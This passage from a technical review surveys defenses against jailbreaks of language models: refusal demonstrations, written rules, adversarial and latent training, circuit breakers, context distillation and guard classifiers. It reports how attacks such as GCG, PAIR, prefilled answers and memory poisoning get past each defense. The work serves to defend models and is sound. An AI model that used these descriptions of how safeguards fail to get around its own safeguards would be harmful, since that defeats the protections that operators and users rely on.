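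Choi and colleagues tested both kinds of poisoning on their guard. One attacker controlled the feedback the guard learned from, and another wrote false entries directly into the memory. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the ASR rose from 2.1% with a clean memory to at most 2.5%. False refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4% when the attacker controlled the feedback, and to 32.1% when the attacker could write to the memory. Giving unchecked entries a tenth of the normal weight in the search brought the false refusal rate back to 10.8%.

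The low ASR probably doesn't carry over to a model that answers users. The guard treats its memory as advice, and a separate check rejected 33% to 44% of the poisoned entries that the search found. SCR puts its examples into the prompt for the answering model to imitate and has no such check. Even for the guard, the tests didn't include an attacker who has both the memory and the guard's instructions and writes entries to exploit them.

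An example store could borrow one idea from the guard's memory, where each entry describes a kind of attack together with a similar harmless request that the guard should allow. When Choi and colleagues stopped the guard from learning from such pairs, false refusals rose from 3.5% to 15.3% on HarmBench and from 6.3% to 26.2% on tasks for agents. If a store contains only refusals, its examples also fit the rule "refuse everything".

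Another way to limit the damage is to add demonstrations only when a message looks suspicious. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) does this for models that read images as well as text, using a harmfulness detector to determine when to add safe examples. Most harmless messages are left unchanged, but harmful messages that the detector doesn't flag get no safe examples.

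### Writing rules instead of examples

A developer can also turn the attacks into written advice. An early example is Zhou, Han and colleagues' *Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game* (2024), which pits an attacking model against a defending one for ten rounds.

The game starts with 80 human-written jailbreaks. An evaluator sorts them into those that worked on the defended model and those that failed. For each failure, the attacker finds a similar jailbreak that worked, compares the two, writes down why the successful one worked, and uses that explanation to rewrite the failed one.

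The defender does the reverse. For each successful attack, a helper model writes a milder version that the defended model refuses, compares the two, and proposes a strategy that would have stopped the successful one. If the strategy works in a test, the helper merges it into a list of about ten general rules, which becomes the system prompt for the next round. The defender also studies harmless requests that the model wrongly refused, so that the rules don't become too strict.

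Zhou and colleagues tested the rules against ten kinds of attack. The table gives the average ASR, including for a version in which the defender wrote rules from the original 80 jailbreaks without the attacker.

| Model | No defense | Fixed refusals (ICD) | Rules, no game | Rules, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 40.7% | 20.7% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 75.6% | 71.3% | 57.3% | 58.5% |
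| Vicuna 7B | 64.5% | 59.3% | 55.7% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The rules worked better than fixed refusals wherever many attacks were still succeeding. The game itself added little, except on Vicuna. Nearly all the improvement on GPT-3.5 came from writing rules about jailbreaks the researchers already had.

The difference between models is larger than the difference between methods. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to GPT-3.5 being better at understanding and following the rules. A rule about role-play helps only if the model can recognize role-play in a message, whereas an example shows the model an instance. If this explanation is right, rules should have become more useful as models improved. The rules also raised over-refusal on GPT-3.5 from 32.5% of harmless test questions to 55.0%, compared with 34.0% for fixed refusals.

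Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, combine rules with retrieval. Their memory starts empty. After each answer, a judge model checks whether an attack succeeded. If one did, the system writes a rule that describes the disguise but not the harmful topic, so one rule about nested stories can cover any harmful topic placed inside such a story. For each later message, a classifier identifies the disguise and the system retrieves at most two matching rules. On Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a batch of 20 attacks was enough to bring the attack success rate close to zero for each of four attack families.

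They also ran fixed refusals on Qwen2.5 7B, which allows a comparison on four attacks.

| Attack | Disguise | No defense | Fixed refusals (ICD) | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | Nested fiction | 14.6% | 1% | 3.5% |
| FlipAttack | Scrambled text | 30.4% | 0% | 0.4% |
| CodeChameleon | Encoding and code | 57.0% | 23% | 1.4% |
| ReNeLLM | A task around the request | 27.0% | 43% | 1.1% |

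Fixed refusals were slightly better on the two attacks they worked against and far worse on the other two. On ReNeLLM, they seem to have made the model less safe. But when Chen and colleagues tested fixed refusals against the same attack on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the ASR fell from 61% to 34%. The two studies used different judges, so fixed refusals may not consistently cause the harm Hu and Hooi found.

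The whole difference also can't be credited to the wording of the rules. Hu and Hooi's system has a separate step that can order the model to refuse, and when they removed it and gave the model the rules only as reminders, the ASR rose substantially. It also rose when they put every rule in the prompt instead of only the relevant ones. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would retrieve matching examples and matching rules for the same attacks and give both methods the same power to force a refusal. The rules also made the system wrongly refuse more harmless questions. The rate rose from 3.6% to 9.6% after the system had learned from all four attacks, although Hu and Hooi state in their abstract that over-refusal does not increase.

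Examples and rules have different weaknesses, which is a good reason to keep both. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a detector that first compares a message with stored jailbreaks, then checks any message that doesn't match against summaries of known strategies. In the bookshop, the stored examples would catch a customer who copies last week's trick, and a rule about fictional characters who are free to tell secrets might catch one who invents a new trick.

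### Position and the surrounding prompt

The developer also has to decide where to place the chosen example. The original defense puts the refusals first, so the attacker's examples of harmful compliance come after them. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) instead appends one fixed refusal to the end of the prompt, which adds the same length however many harmful examples the attacker supplies. In the simple Bayesian account, the order of the evidence makes no difference, so placing the refusal last should help only if models give later text more weight. The section on prompt injection covers a test of placement on Gemini.

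The rest of the prompt matters too. Wang and colleagues' study of role prompts and task prompts, introduced in the previous section, covered four benchmarks (AdvBench, HarmBench, SG-Bench and XSTest) and compared refusals with harmless questions and answers under both kinds of prompt.

The two most striking results both come from Qwen-7B on AdvBench. Using example refusals with the role prompt raised the share of safe answers by 4.5 points, while using harmless examples with the task prompt lowered it by 21.2 points, from 96.5% to 75.3%. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should combine demonstrations with role prompts but not with task prompts.

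The averages support only half of that advice. Demonstrations did more damage alongside a task prompt, but the evidence that they help alongside a role prompt is weak. The paper reports that refusals added 2.2 points on average under the role prompt and subtracted 8.7 under the task prompt, but the role figure leaves out Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode and the task figure includes it. With all five models in both averages, refusals lowered scores by 0.9 points under the role prompt. Across the four benchmarks, the average effect under the role prompt was also slightly negative for every kind of example.

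In its reasoning mode, where it writes out its thoughts before answering, Qwen3-8B gave safe answers to 52.0% of jailbreaks with no defense, compared with 75.6% in its ordinary mode. Both system prompts helped a lot in reasoning mode, but every kind of demonstration reduced the benefit. Under the role prompt, refusals lowered the safe share by 13.2 points and harmless examples lowered it by 5.0. Wang and colleagues suggest that each step of reasoning gives the attack another chance to persuade the model. They tested demonstrations with only this one reasoning mode, so the result is a reason for caution about reasoning models but does not yet establish a general pattern.

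Their explanation is that examples reinforce a role but draw attention away from a task. In their formula for the second effect, the instruction's share of the attention falls roughly as L₀/(L₀ + L), where L₀ is the length of the instruction and L is the length of the examples.

Wang and colleagues didn't measure attention, and they call the dilution explanation a hypothesis. Their results fit it badly. Dilution depends on length, so harmless examples should weaken a task prompt too. But on Qwen3-8B, harmless examples raised the safe share on AdvBench from 93.1% to 97.8%, while refusal examples lowered it to 82.4%, so the content of the examples clearly mattered. The study also used only one wording of each prompt, so the effect of roles and tasks can't be separated from the effect of these particular sentences.

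SCR also doesn't fit the advice neatly. The instruction above its retrieved examples begins by telling the model its task, which makes it a task prompt, yet adding relevant refusals there coincided with large drops in the ASR. Perhaps well-matched examples make up for whatever is lost by using such an instruction. Until someone tests that directly, a developer has to try the actual prompt, examples and model together.

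## Fine-tuning the model on red-team attacks

A prompt has room for only a few demonstrations, whereas fine-tuning can use thousands of recorded attacks. But the developer can't easily tell what the model has learned from those attacks.

### Building the training set

The developer gathers successful attacks, produces a safe answer to each, and mixes in harmless requests. The developer then trains the model on this data and attacks it again to see which attacks still work.

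People can write both the attacks and the answers. In Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023), annotators wrote prompts that combined a risky topic, such as theft or medical advice, with a style, such as role-play or a false premise. They then wrote safe answers that dealt with any immediate danger, explained the risk and added useful information where possible. After a few thousand examples, the model's own safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's, so Meta had annotators compare the model's answers instead.

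Programs can also write the attacks. Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRed*, argue that programs which rewrite a starting list of harmful requests produce attacks too similar to that list. Their attacker instead writes from the viewpoints of many invented characters. A second model then predicts how many of six small models each prompt would defeat. Prompts predicted to defeat all six worked 82% of the time on GPT-4o, which was not one of the six. Predicting success takes little compute because no target has to answer, but a developer should still try the prompts on its own model, since training on attacks the model already refuses would help little.

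The harmless data consists of ordinary questions and answers, and it keeps the model from learning to refuse everything. In one experiment, Meta kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added up to 100,000 safety examples. Safety scores rose and average helpfulness stayed level, but the model wrongly refused more borderline questions. A later section covers these refusals.

### What the losses teach

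With harmless data included, the supervised loss from the introduction becomes

L(θ) = −α·E[log p_θ(y | x)] − (1−α)·E[log p_θ(y′ | x′)]

Here x is an attack and y is its corrected answer, x′ is a harmless request and y′ is its answer, E is an average over the training data, and α sets the balance between the attacks and the harmless requests. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write y, so it trains the model to imitate the corrected answer. It does not use the bad answer that the red team recorded.

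A preference loss also uses the bad answer, written ŷ. A common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), is

L(θ) = −log σ(βh), with h = log[p_θ(y|x)/p₀(y|x)] − log[p_θ(ŷ|x)/p₀(ŷ|x)]

where p₀ is the model before training, β is a constant and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At the start h is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the bookshop's polite refusal four times as likely as before and the murderer's name a quarter as likely. Then h = log 16, and with β = 1 the loss falls to 0.06.

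This loss teaches the model to prefer one answer to another. But h would also be log 16 if the refusal stayed as likely as before and the bad answer became a sixteenth as likely. The model could then give another bad answer, such as a heavy hint, so developers often combine the two losses or add further terms.

### Training on a fixed set of attacks

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) reports an unusually clear before-and-after test of fine-tuning. Its search for attacks fills a grid of 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. At each step, a language model rewrites an attack from one cell to suit another. A judge model compares the target's responses to the new attack and the one already in that cell, and keeps the attack that drew the more unsafe response. A trick that works for fraud can therefore spread to other topics.

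They ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B and collected 1,500 attacks. They trained on 1,200 and held back 300 for testing. Llama 2-chat 70B wrote the refusals, with a system prompt to keep it safe.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ASR on held-out attacks, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| ASR on held-out attacks, judged by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| ASR of PAIR, a different attack | 14% | 0% |
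| ASR when the search runs again on the model | 92% | 39% |
| Helpfulness score | 0.518 | 0.513 |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 41.2% | 40.5% |

An ASR of 0.3% means that about one of the 300 held-out attacks still worked. These attacks came from the same search, target and 100 cells as the training data, so the test was static and in-distribution. When the search could adapt to the trained model, it found working attacks for 39% of the grid. The training made the model much harder to attack, but the held-out result greatly overstates the improvement. Samvelyan and colleagues expect more rounds of searching and training to help further.

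The helpfulness score fell by 0.5 percentage points, which the researchers attribute to training only on attacks. The score came from a reward model, so it doesn't directly measure how often the fine-tuned model refuses harmless requests.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) reports that Rainbow Teaming also helped Meta evaluate and improve the safety of Llama 3, a released model. Yet when the researchers ran the search on Llama 3-Instruct 8B, about 92% of the resulting attacks worked, so the training left many vulnerabilities. Without a comparison to a version not trained on these attacks, this result can't show how much the training helped.

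### Fresh attacks inside the training loop

A developer can also generate new attacks while training is under way, so that the attacker keeps up with the model. The usual way to write this is as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in T(x) of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The attacker looks for the change δ that maximizes the loss, within the set T(x) of changes allowed to prompt x. The developer then adjusts the weights θ to reduce that worst-case loss. With language models, the attacker usually wants a particular bad answer ŷ, so it looks for the δ that makes ŷ most likely.

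Searching for new attacks during training is slow. GCG, the gradient-based search that adds a string of characters to a request, needs about 20 minutes on one high-end processor to produce a single attack on a 7-billion-parameter model. Mazeika and colleagues made this kind of training practical with R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which they published with HarmBench in 2024. R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacks. At each training step it picks 8 of them, improves each with 5 steps of GCG against the current model, and then updates the model's weights. Every 50 steps it restarts a fifth of the pool so that the attacks don't become too similar.

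The pool saves time because an attack on the previous version of the model usually needs only small changes to work on the current one. The full 500 steps took 16 hours on eight processors. Making 4,000 attacks from scratch, at 20 minutes each, would have taken the same processors about a week.

R2D2 adds three losses together. The "toward" loss, −log p_θ(r | x), falls as a fixed refusal r becomes more likely. The "away" loss, −log(1 − p_θ(ŷ | x)), falls as the bad answer becomes less likely. The third is the supervised loss on harmless conversations.

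GCG had an attack success rate of 5.9% against the trained model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. The model improved less against PAIR and other attacks that don't resemble GCG. Mazeika and colleagues suggest training on several different attacks at once.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but would tell one if asked politely. It also answered politely worded harmful requests. Nearly all the harmful requests in its training data were blunt commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse commands.

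Developers now run this kind of loop on agents, using attackers that write ordinary text. OpenAI did this with its browser agent, and Google DeepMind did it with Gemini. The section on prompt injection covers the Gemini results.

### Attacking the model's numbers instead of its text

Most of R2D2's computation goes into searching through text for attacks. A language model converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker who can edit the embeddings can follow the gradient directly to a harmful answer, instead of swapping whole tokens and testing the results.

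Xhonneux and colleagues train against this second kind of attacker. The attacker adds a small vector δᵢ to each token's embedding, with a limit ε on its size, and takes ten gradient steps to make the bad answer more likely. The altered embeddings usually don't match any actual words, so a user couldn't type the attack. They hope that a model trained to resist these attacks will also resist text attacks.

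One weight update took 3.2 seconds, compared with about 1,570 seconds for R2D2. After this training, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time against Zephyr 7B, an open chat model, compared with 40% against the R2D2 version. These rates come from only 40 harmful requests. In another experiment, the researchers trained Gemma with their preference loss but without the attacks, and it became no more robust, which supports the idea that the altered embeddings matter.

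That preference loss, called CAPO, needs no harmless data. It uses the same h as DPO, except that the trained model sees the attacked prompt while the original model sees the clean one. The loss is (h − 1/(2β))², so it rises when h is either above or below its target of 1/(2β). This keeps the model from drifting into refusing everything.

Latent adversarial training moves the attack deeper into the model. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, let the attacker alter the activations, the numbers that pass between layers, at four depths. If f_θ stands for the early layers and g_θ for the rest, the attacker and the developer solve

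attacker: min over δ of L(g_θ(f_θ(x) + δ), ŷ)

developer: min over θ of L(g_θ(f_θ(x) + δ), y)

Activations represent a request more abstractly than its wording does, so one change to them might stand in for many differently worded attacks. The researchers combined changes to activations with changes to embeddings and compared the result with ordinary refusal training on Llama 3 8B.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With altered embeddings and activations |
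|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilled answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many harmful examples plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue. Ordinary refusal training helped against this and against GCG, but PAIR succeeded more often than before. Adding the altered numbers lowered all four attack success rates, while the MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The true success rates may be lower, because the researchers found that in some cases most of the attacks their automatic judge counted as successes were probably failures.

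On Llama 2 7B, the combined method did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model. It used about 36 times fewer processor hours, and this figure is a better guide to what a developer would save.

Later work tries to combine the benefits of text attacks and embedding attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, a 2025 method that adds some text attacks to the embedding attacks with a similar running time. It also cites evidence from Fu and colleagues (2025) that training on added strings of one length can protect against much longer ones, with the protected length growing as the square of the training length. A developer could then search for short strings, which take less compute to find. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning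 Theory* (2026) uses a theory of learning from prompts to study why training on embedding attacks helps against text attacks.

### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method, circuit breakers, that doesn't need attacks. Jailbreaks differ enormously but all have to end in a harmful answer, so the method trains the model to become incoherent when it starts writing one.

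The training data contains harmful answers and ordinary conversations. The researchers remove the requests that led to the harmful answers, because a request might trigger the model's usual refusal before the harmful activations appear. Their harmful answers were synthetic, but a developer could also use those in red-team records, which supervised training discards.

Let r₀ be the original model's activations on a text and r the new model's activations on the same text. The two losses are

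harmful answers: max(0, cos(r, r₀))

ordinary text: ‖r − r₀‖

The cosine is 1 when the old and new activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training on harmful answers therefore turns the new activations away from the old ones until they are at right angles, and no further. The other loss keeps activations on ordinary text as they were. Training begins with all the weight on the loss for harmful answers and gradually shifts until both losses count equally. Afterwards, a jailbreak may still get the model to begin a harmful answer, but the answer should soon turn into nonsense or break off.

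The same study compared circuit breakers with R2D2 on models built from Mistral 7B.

| Attack | Ordinary safety training | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| AutoDAN | 93.4% | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Prefilled answer | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Average of ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |

R2D2 did best on GCG, the attack it trained on, and gave little protection against PAIR. Circuit breakers gave more even protection, as expected of a method that doesn't depend on the attack. On Llama 3 8B, they lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from 38.1% to 3.8%. But nobody had yet designed attacks specifically for circuit breakers, and *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) soon reached a 100% ASR by improving the attack on embeddings, as the section on adaptive attackers discusses.

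### How deep the training goes

R2D2's trouble with polite requests shows that a model can reduce its loss without learning what makes a request harmful. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for why this is easy in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with and without safety training on the same harmful answers. At each token they measured the KL divergence, which is 0 when two models predict the next token identically and grows as their predictions differ. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that, which means safety training had mostly changed how answers begin.

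The version of Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. Starting its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the rate to 2.1%. A model that has learned to start its answers this way therefore has little more to gain from safety training.

The arithmetic of probability allows the same shortcut. The probability of a bad answer is

p(ŷ | x) = p(ŷ₁ | x) · p(ŷ₂, ŷ₃, … | x, ŷ₁)

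and training can make the product tiny by reducing only the first factor. An attacker who supplies the first token removes that factor. Llama 2-Chat, which is normally very safe, gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time when the attacker wrote the first 5 tokens and 57.0% when the attacker wrote 40.

This suggests how training can teach a model to refuse based on an attack's surface features. If safety depends on a choice made at the very start of the answer, then anything the training attacks have in common, such as a blunt command, a string of nonsense or a game of make-believe, can become the signal to refuse. Relying on that signal lowers the loss as much as recognizing the harm would. The link to surface features is an inference, because Qi and colleagues measured the model's answers rather than what in the prompt triggered them.

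They also tested a remedy. In half of their safety examples, the model's answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then broke into a refusal. People rarely write such answers, so ordinary training data doesn't contain them. The loss for these examples is

−log p_θ(r | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

where r is the refusal and k the number of harmful tokens before it. After fine-tuning on 256 safety examples and a set of harmless ones, the model withstood prefilled answers far better.

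| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| GCG on HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The impressive results at the top are for the kind of attack used in training, at lengths the training covered. The GCG results are a better test of whether deeper training helps in general, and the attack success rate for GCG fell by half to three quarters.

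Researchers disagree about the cause of shallow training. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes it to the token-by-token loss that nearly all training methods share, because that loss corrects early tokens more strongly. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes it more to the data. In ordinary examples, a refusal that has begun continues as a refusal, which the model could already predict before safety training, so training mostly corrects the opening. The recovery examples support this second explanation, since Qi and colleagues changed the data but kept the usual loss, and the effect reached much further into the answer.

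Other methods can also make training affect more of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that preference training in stages suppressed unsafe answers about three times as strongly as standard DPO. Between tokens 20 and 100, its measure of suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0, and the models resisted prefilled answers better. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports that the trained model differed greatly from the original throughout its answers to safety prompts and only slightly on general prompts. But a large difference shows only that training changed the model at that point, so attacks are still the better test of whether the change made it safer.

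Depth may also be the wrong goal. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment of the request and a decision before it answers. Training then changes the model mainly around the decision, which guides the rest of the answer. The method keeps the advantage of acting early but replaces a stock apology with an explicit judgment, which is harder for an attacker to bypass than a few opening words.

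Reasoning models are a further complication because they write out their thoughts before they answer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to estimate how strongly a model was inclined to refuse. In reasoning models with poor safety scores, that inclination apparently held up for much of the reasoning, then dropped sharply near the end, just before the answer. Safer models showed little or no drop.

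A model may even represent an answer as harmful while producing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn partway through harmful answers and read the activations at those tokens. As answers grew longer, the activations made it easier to tell harmful ones from harmless ones. Better training might therefore mainly need to connect this internal representation of harm to the model's behavior.

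### Context distillation

A developer who has a good protective prompt can use fine-tuning to make its effect permanent. In context distillation, the model answers with the prompt in place and is then trained to give the same answers without it.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced the method with the loss

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the fixed prompt, X is text from a large collection, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model being trained. D_KL is the same KL divergence as before, so the loss is 0 when the trained model without the prompt gives the same probabilities as the original model with it.

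Distillation differs from fine-tuning on the text of the prompt. If the prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 63, a model with that prompt in its context predicts 64 next, whereas fine-tuning on the list only makes a model more likely to predict lists of numbers. Similarly, fine-tuning on a prompt full of refused requests would teach the model that such conversations are common, while distillation teaches it to respond as if the prompt were in its context.

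For a defense, X is the answer y to an attack x, and the loss becomes

L(θ) = E[ log p₀(y | C, x) − log p_θ(y | x) ], with y drawn from p₀(· | C, x)

Only the second term depends on θ, so minimizing the expression is the same as supervised fine-tuning on answers the prompted model wrote. Some of the methods described earlier are therefore similar to context distillation. The Gemini team produced its corrected answers by putting a warning in the prompt, and the refusals in the Rainbow Teaming experiment came from a larger model with a protective system prompt.

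The prompt C can consist of demonstrations. In the original experiment, it contained 14 example conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, none of which showed a refusal. Distillation reduced toxic text about as much as the prompt itself did. Human raters preferred the prompted model to the distilled one only about 53% of the time, so the distilled model kept most of the prompt's benefit. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) likewise concludes that a model can absorb concrete examples this way. The bookshop could therefore put its refusal demonstrations in the prompt, collect the assistant's answers to a few hundred attacks, train on them, and delete the demonstrations.

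Meta used context distillation for safety in Llama 2. It put a short instruction to be safe and responsible before each adversarial prompt, then trained the model to give the resulting answers without the instruction. More specific instructions, with an answer template for each category of risk, made the answers even safer. But distillation made some good answers vague, and using it on harmless requests led to more false refusals. Meta therefore applied it only to adversarial prompts and kept the new answer only when a reward model scored it above the original.

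That filter matters because distillation copies the prompted model's mistakes as well as its good answers. For example, refusal demonstrations made Qwen3-8B less safe in its reasoning mode, and a developer who distilled those answers without checking them would train the less safe behavior into the model's weights.

The distilled model may also fall short of the prompted one. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) points out that Meta still used a safety prompt when it evaluated Llama 2, because the prompt improved the results further. Such a gap may arise because the distilled model trains only on answers written with the prompt, never on its own mistakes. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) has the distilled model write its own answers without the prompt, then trains it to match the prompted model's probabilities at each token. If the distilled model starts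 a bad answer, it can learn how the prompted model would have continued from there.

Keeping the prompt as a backup can do harm. *When Context Returns* (2026) found that after this kind of training, a model can perform worse with the original prompt than without it. A developer who moves demonstrations into the weights should therefore test the new model with and without them in the prompt before deciding whether to keep them there.

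## Classifiers that screen inputs and outputs

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe early experiments at Anthropic in which they fine-tuned a model on successful red-team attacks to reduce its harmful behavior. The improvement didn't reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to code, so they turned to guard classifiers, which block harmful inputs and outputs without changing the model that answers.

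### From text to a decision

An input guard scores the user's message before the model answers. The system puts the message into a template that describes the task, and if the score reaches the threshold τ, the model never runs. An output guard scores the model's answer during or after generation.

The bookshop's input classifier has to recognize that a game of make-believe is a trick, while its output classifier only has to detect a murderer's name.

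Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, show a simple way to get a score from a language model. Their guard is a version of Meta's Llama 2 7B. Its prompt contains a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's. The guard must begin its reply with "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of "unsafe" is the score. After "unsafe", it lists the forbidden categories that the text falls under.

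### Setting the threshold when attacks are rare

Suppose the bookshop receives 100,000 messages a month and 100 of them are attacks. The table shows how a made-up but fairly good guard might perform at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Attacks missed | Harmless messages blocked | Attacks as a share of blocked messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 1,998 (2%) | 5% |
| 0.6 | 5 | 500 (0.5%) | 16% |
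| 0.9 | 20 | 50 (0.05%) | 62% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.3 stops 19 more attacks and turns away nearly 2,000 more innocent customers. The last column is the guard's precision. If π is the share of messages that are attacks, t the share of attacks the guard blocks and f its false positive rate, then

precision = πt / (πt + (1−π)f)

With only 10 attacks a month, precision at the middle threshold falls from 16% to 2%, although the guard itself is no worse.

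A guard's published score depends partly on the share of harmful prompts in the test set. Researchers often report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The curve plots precision against recall, the share of harmful prompts the guard catches, at every threshold. A perfect guard scores 1. Llama Guard scored 0.945 on its own test prompts, but about 48% of the prompts in its dataset were harmful. Its precision would be far lower on traffic with one attack per thousand messages.

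A developer can instead set a limit on false alarms and then look for the thresholds that catch the most attacks within it. Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds for their input and output guards together this way. One of their limits was that the guards could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs.

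### Red-team data in the guard's weights, prompt or store

A guard built from a language model can learn from attacks through fine-tuning or through demonstrations in its prompt, just as the answering model can. Llama Guard's training data began with attacks that Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote in 2022. Inan and colleagues kept the first message of each attack, had a Llama model write both compliant and refusing answers, and asked Meta's in-house red team to label the prompts and answers. This gave 13,997 labeled pairs, and three quarters of them were used for training. On the rest, Llama Guard scored 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for answers, compared with 0.764 and 0.769 for OpenAI's moderation service. The test favored Llama Guard because it had been trained on the same categories and on labels from the same team.

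Changing Llama Guard's prompt improved its score on 1,680 examples that OpenAI had labeled by its own rules. It scored 0.837 with its original categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in the prompt. Adding two to four examples per category, including some harmless requests that looked harmful, raised the score to 0.872, slightly above the 0.856 of OpenAI's service.

A prompt can hold only a few examples, so in *Class-RAG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) at Meta give the classifier a searchable store of labelled examples. For each message, the system retrieves the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones, each with a short explanation of its label. A fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model then scores the message using these examples. The researchers compared this system with a Llama 3 8B classifier fine-tuned on the same dataset without a store.

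The test data consists of requests to image generators, some with altered spelling such as typos, extra punctuation or look-alike characters. The results therefore cover harmful subject matter and crude attempts to disguise it, but not role-play or other persuasive jailbreaks.

| Test (AUPRC) | Fine-tuned guard | Class-RAG | Class-RAG with new examples in its store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar topics, normal spelling | 1.000 | 1.000 | not run |
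| Familiar topics, average over spellings | 0.908 | 0.938 | not run |
| Unfamiliar topics, average over spellings | 0.915 | 0.920 | not run |
| I2P++, an outside dataset | 0.165 | 0.229 | 0.791 |
| I2P++, average over spellings | 0.141 | 0.235 | 0.677 |
| Unsafe Diffusion, an outside dataset | 0.867 | 0.917 | 0.985 |

The store helped only a little against altered spelling. On familiar topics, it helped most against look-alike characters, raising the score from 0.697 to 0.805. On unfamiliar topics, the ordinary fine-tuned guard did better when the attacker joined or split words.

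Updating the store produced much more impressive results. Adding 1,691 examples from the outside datasets more than tripled Class-RAG's score on I2P++ without retraining. Chen and colleagues at Meta estimate that such an update takes minutes to hours, compared with days to weeks for retraining. But the fine-tuned guard never received the new examples, so we can't tell from the test whether adding them to a store works better than retraining on them. The original store also lowered performance somewhat on unfamiliar material. Class-RAG averaged 0.235 on I2P++ when it retrieved examples from that store, which came from a different dataset, and 0.303 with no retrieved examples.

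In another test, reversing every label in the store changed the guard's verdict on 99.5% of the safe requests but only 12.3% of the unsafe ones. Someone who tampers with the store would therefore find it easier to make the guard block harmless requests than to make it let harmful ones through. For a similar reason, adding a safe example may not be enough for the operator to correct a false alarm.

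### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. A non-expert trying to make a chemical weapon would need many correct answers in a row, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is much less useful.

The classifiers' training data starts from a "constitution", a written list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes obtaining restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes school chemistry and the chemistry of cooking. A language model without safety training then writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes accidental refusals, which would otherwise train the classifiers incorrectly.

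The developers then augment the examples with software that translates and paraphrases them, rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combines these changes. They also give a language model descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques and have it write new attacks. A description of a technique the red team discovered can therefore yield training examples on many forbidden topics. Finally, the developers add ordinary harmless text to limit false alarms.

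For the bookshop, the constitution would forbid revealing a mystery's ending but allow describing its opening chapters. The model would write thousands of examples of both, in several languages and many role-play scenarios.

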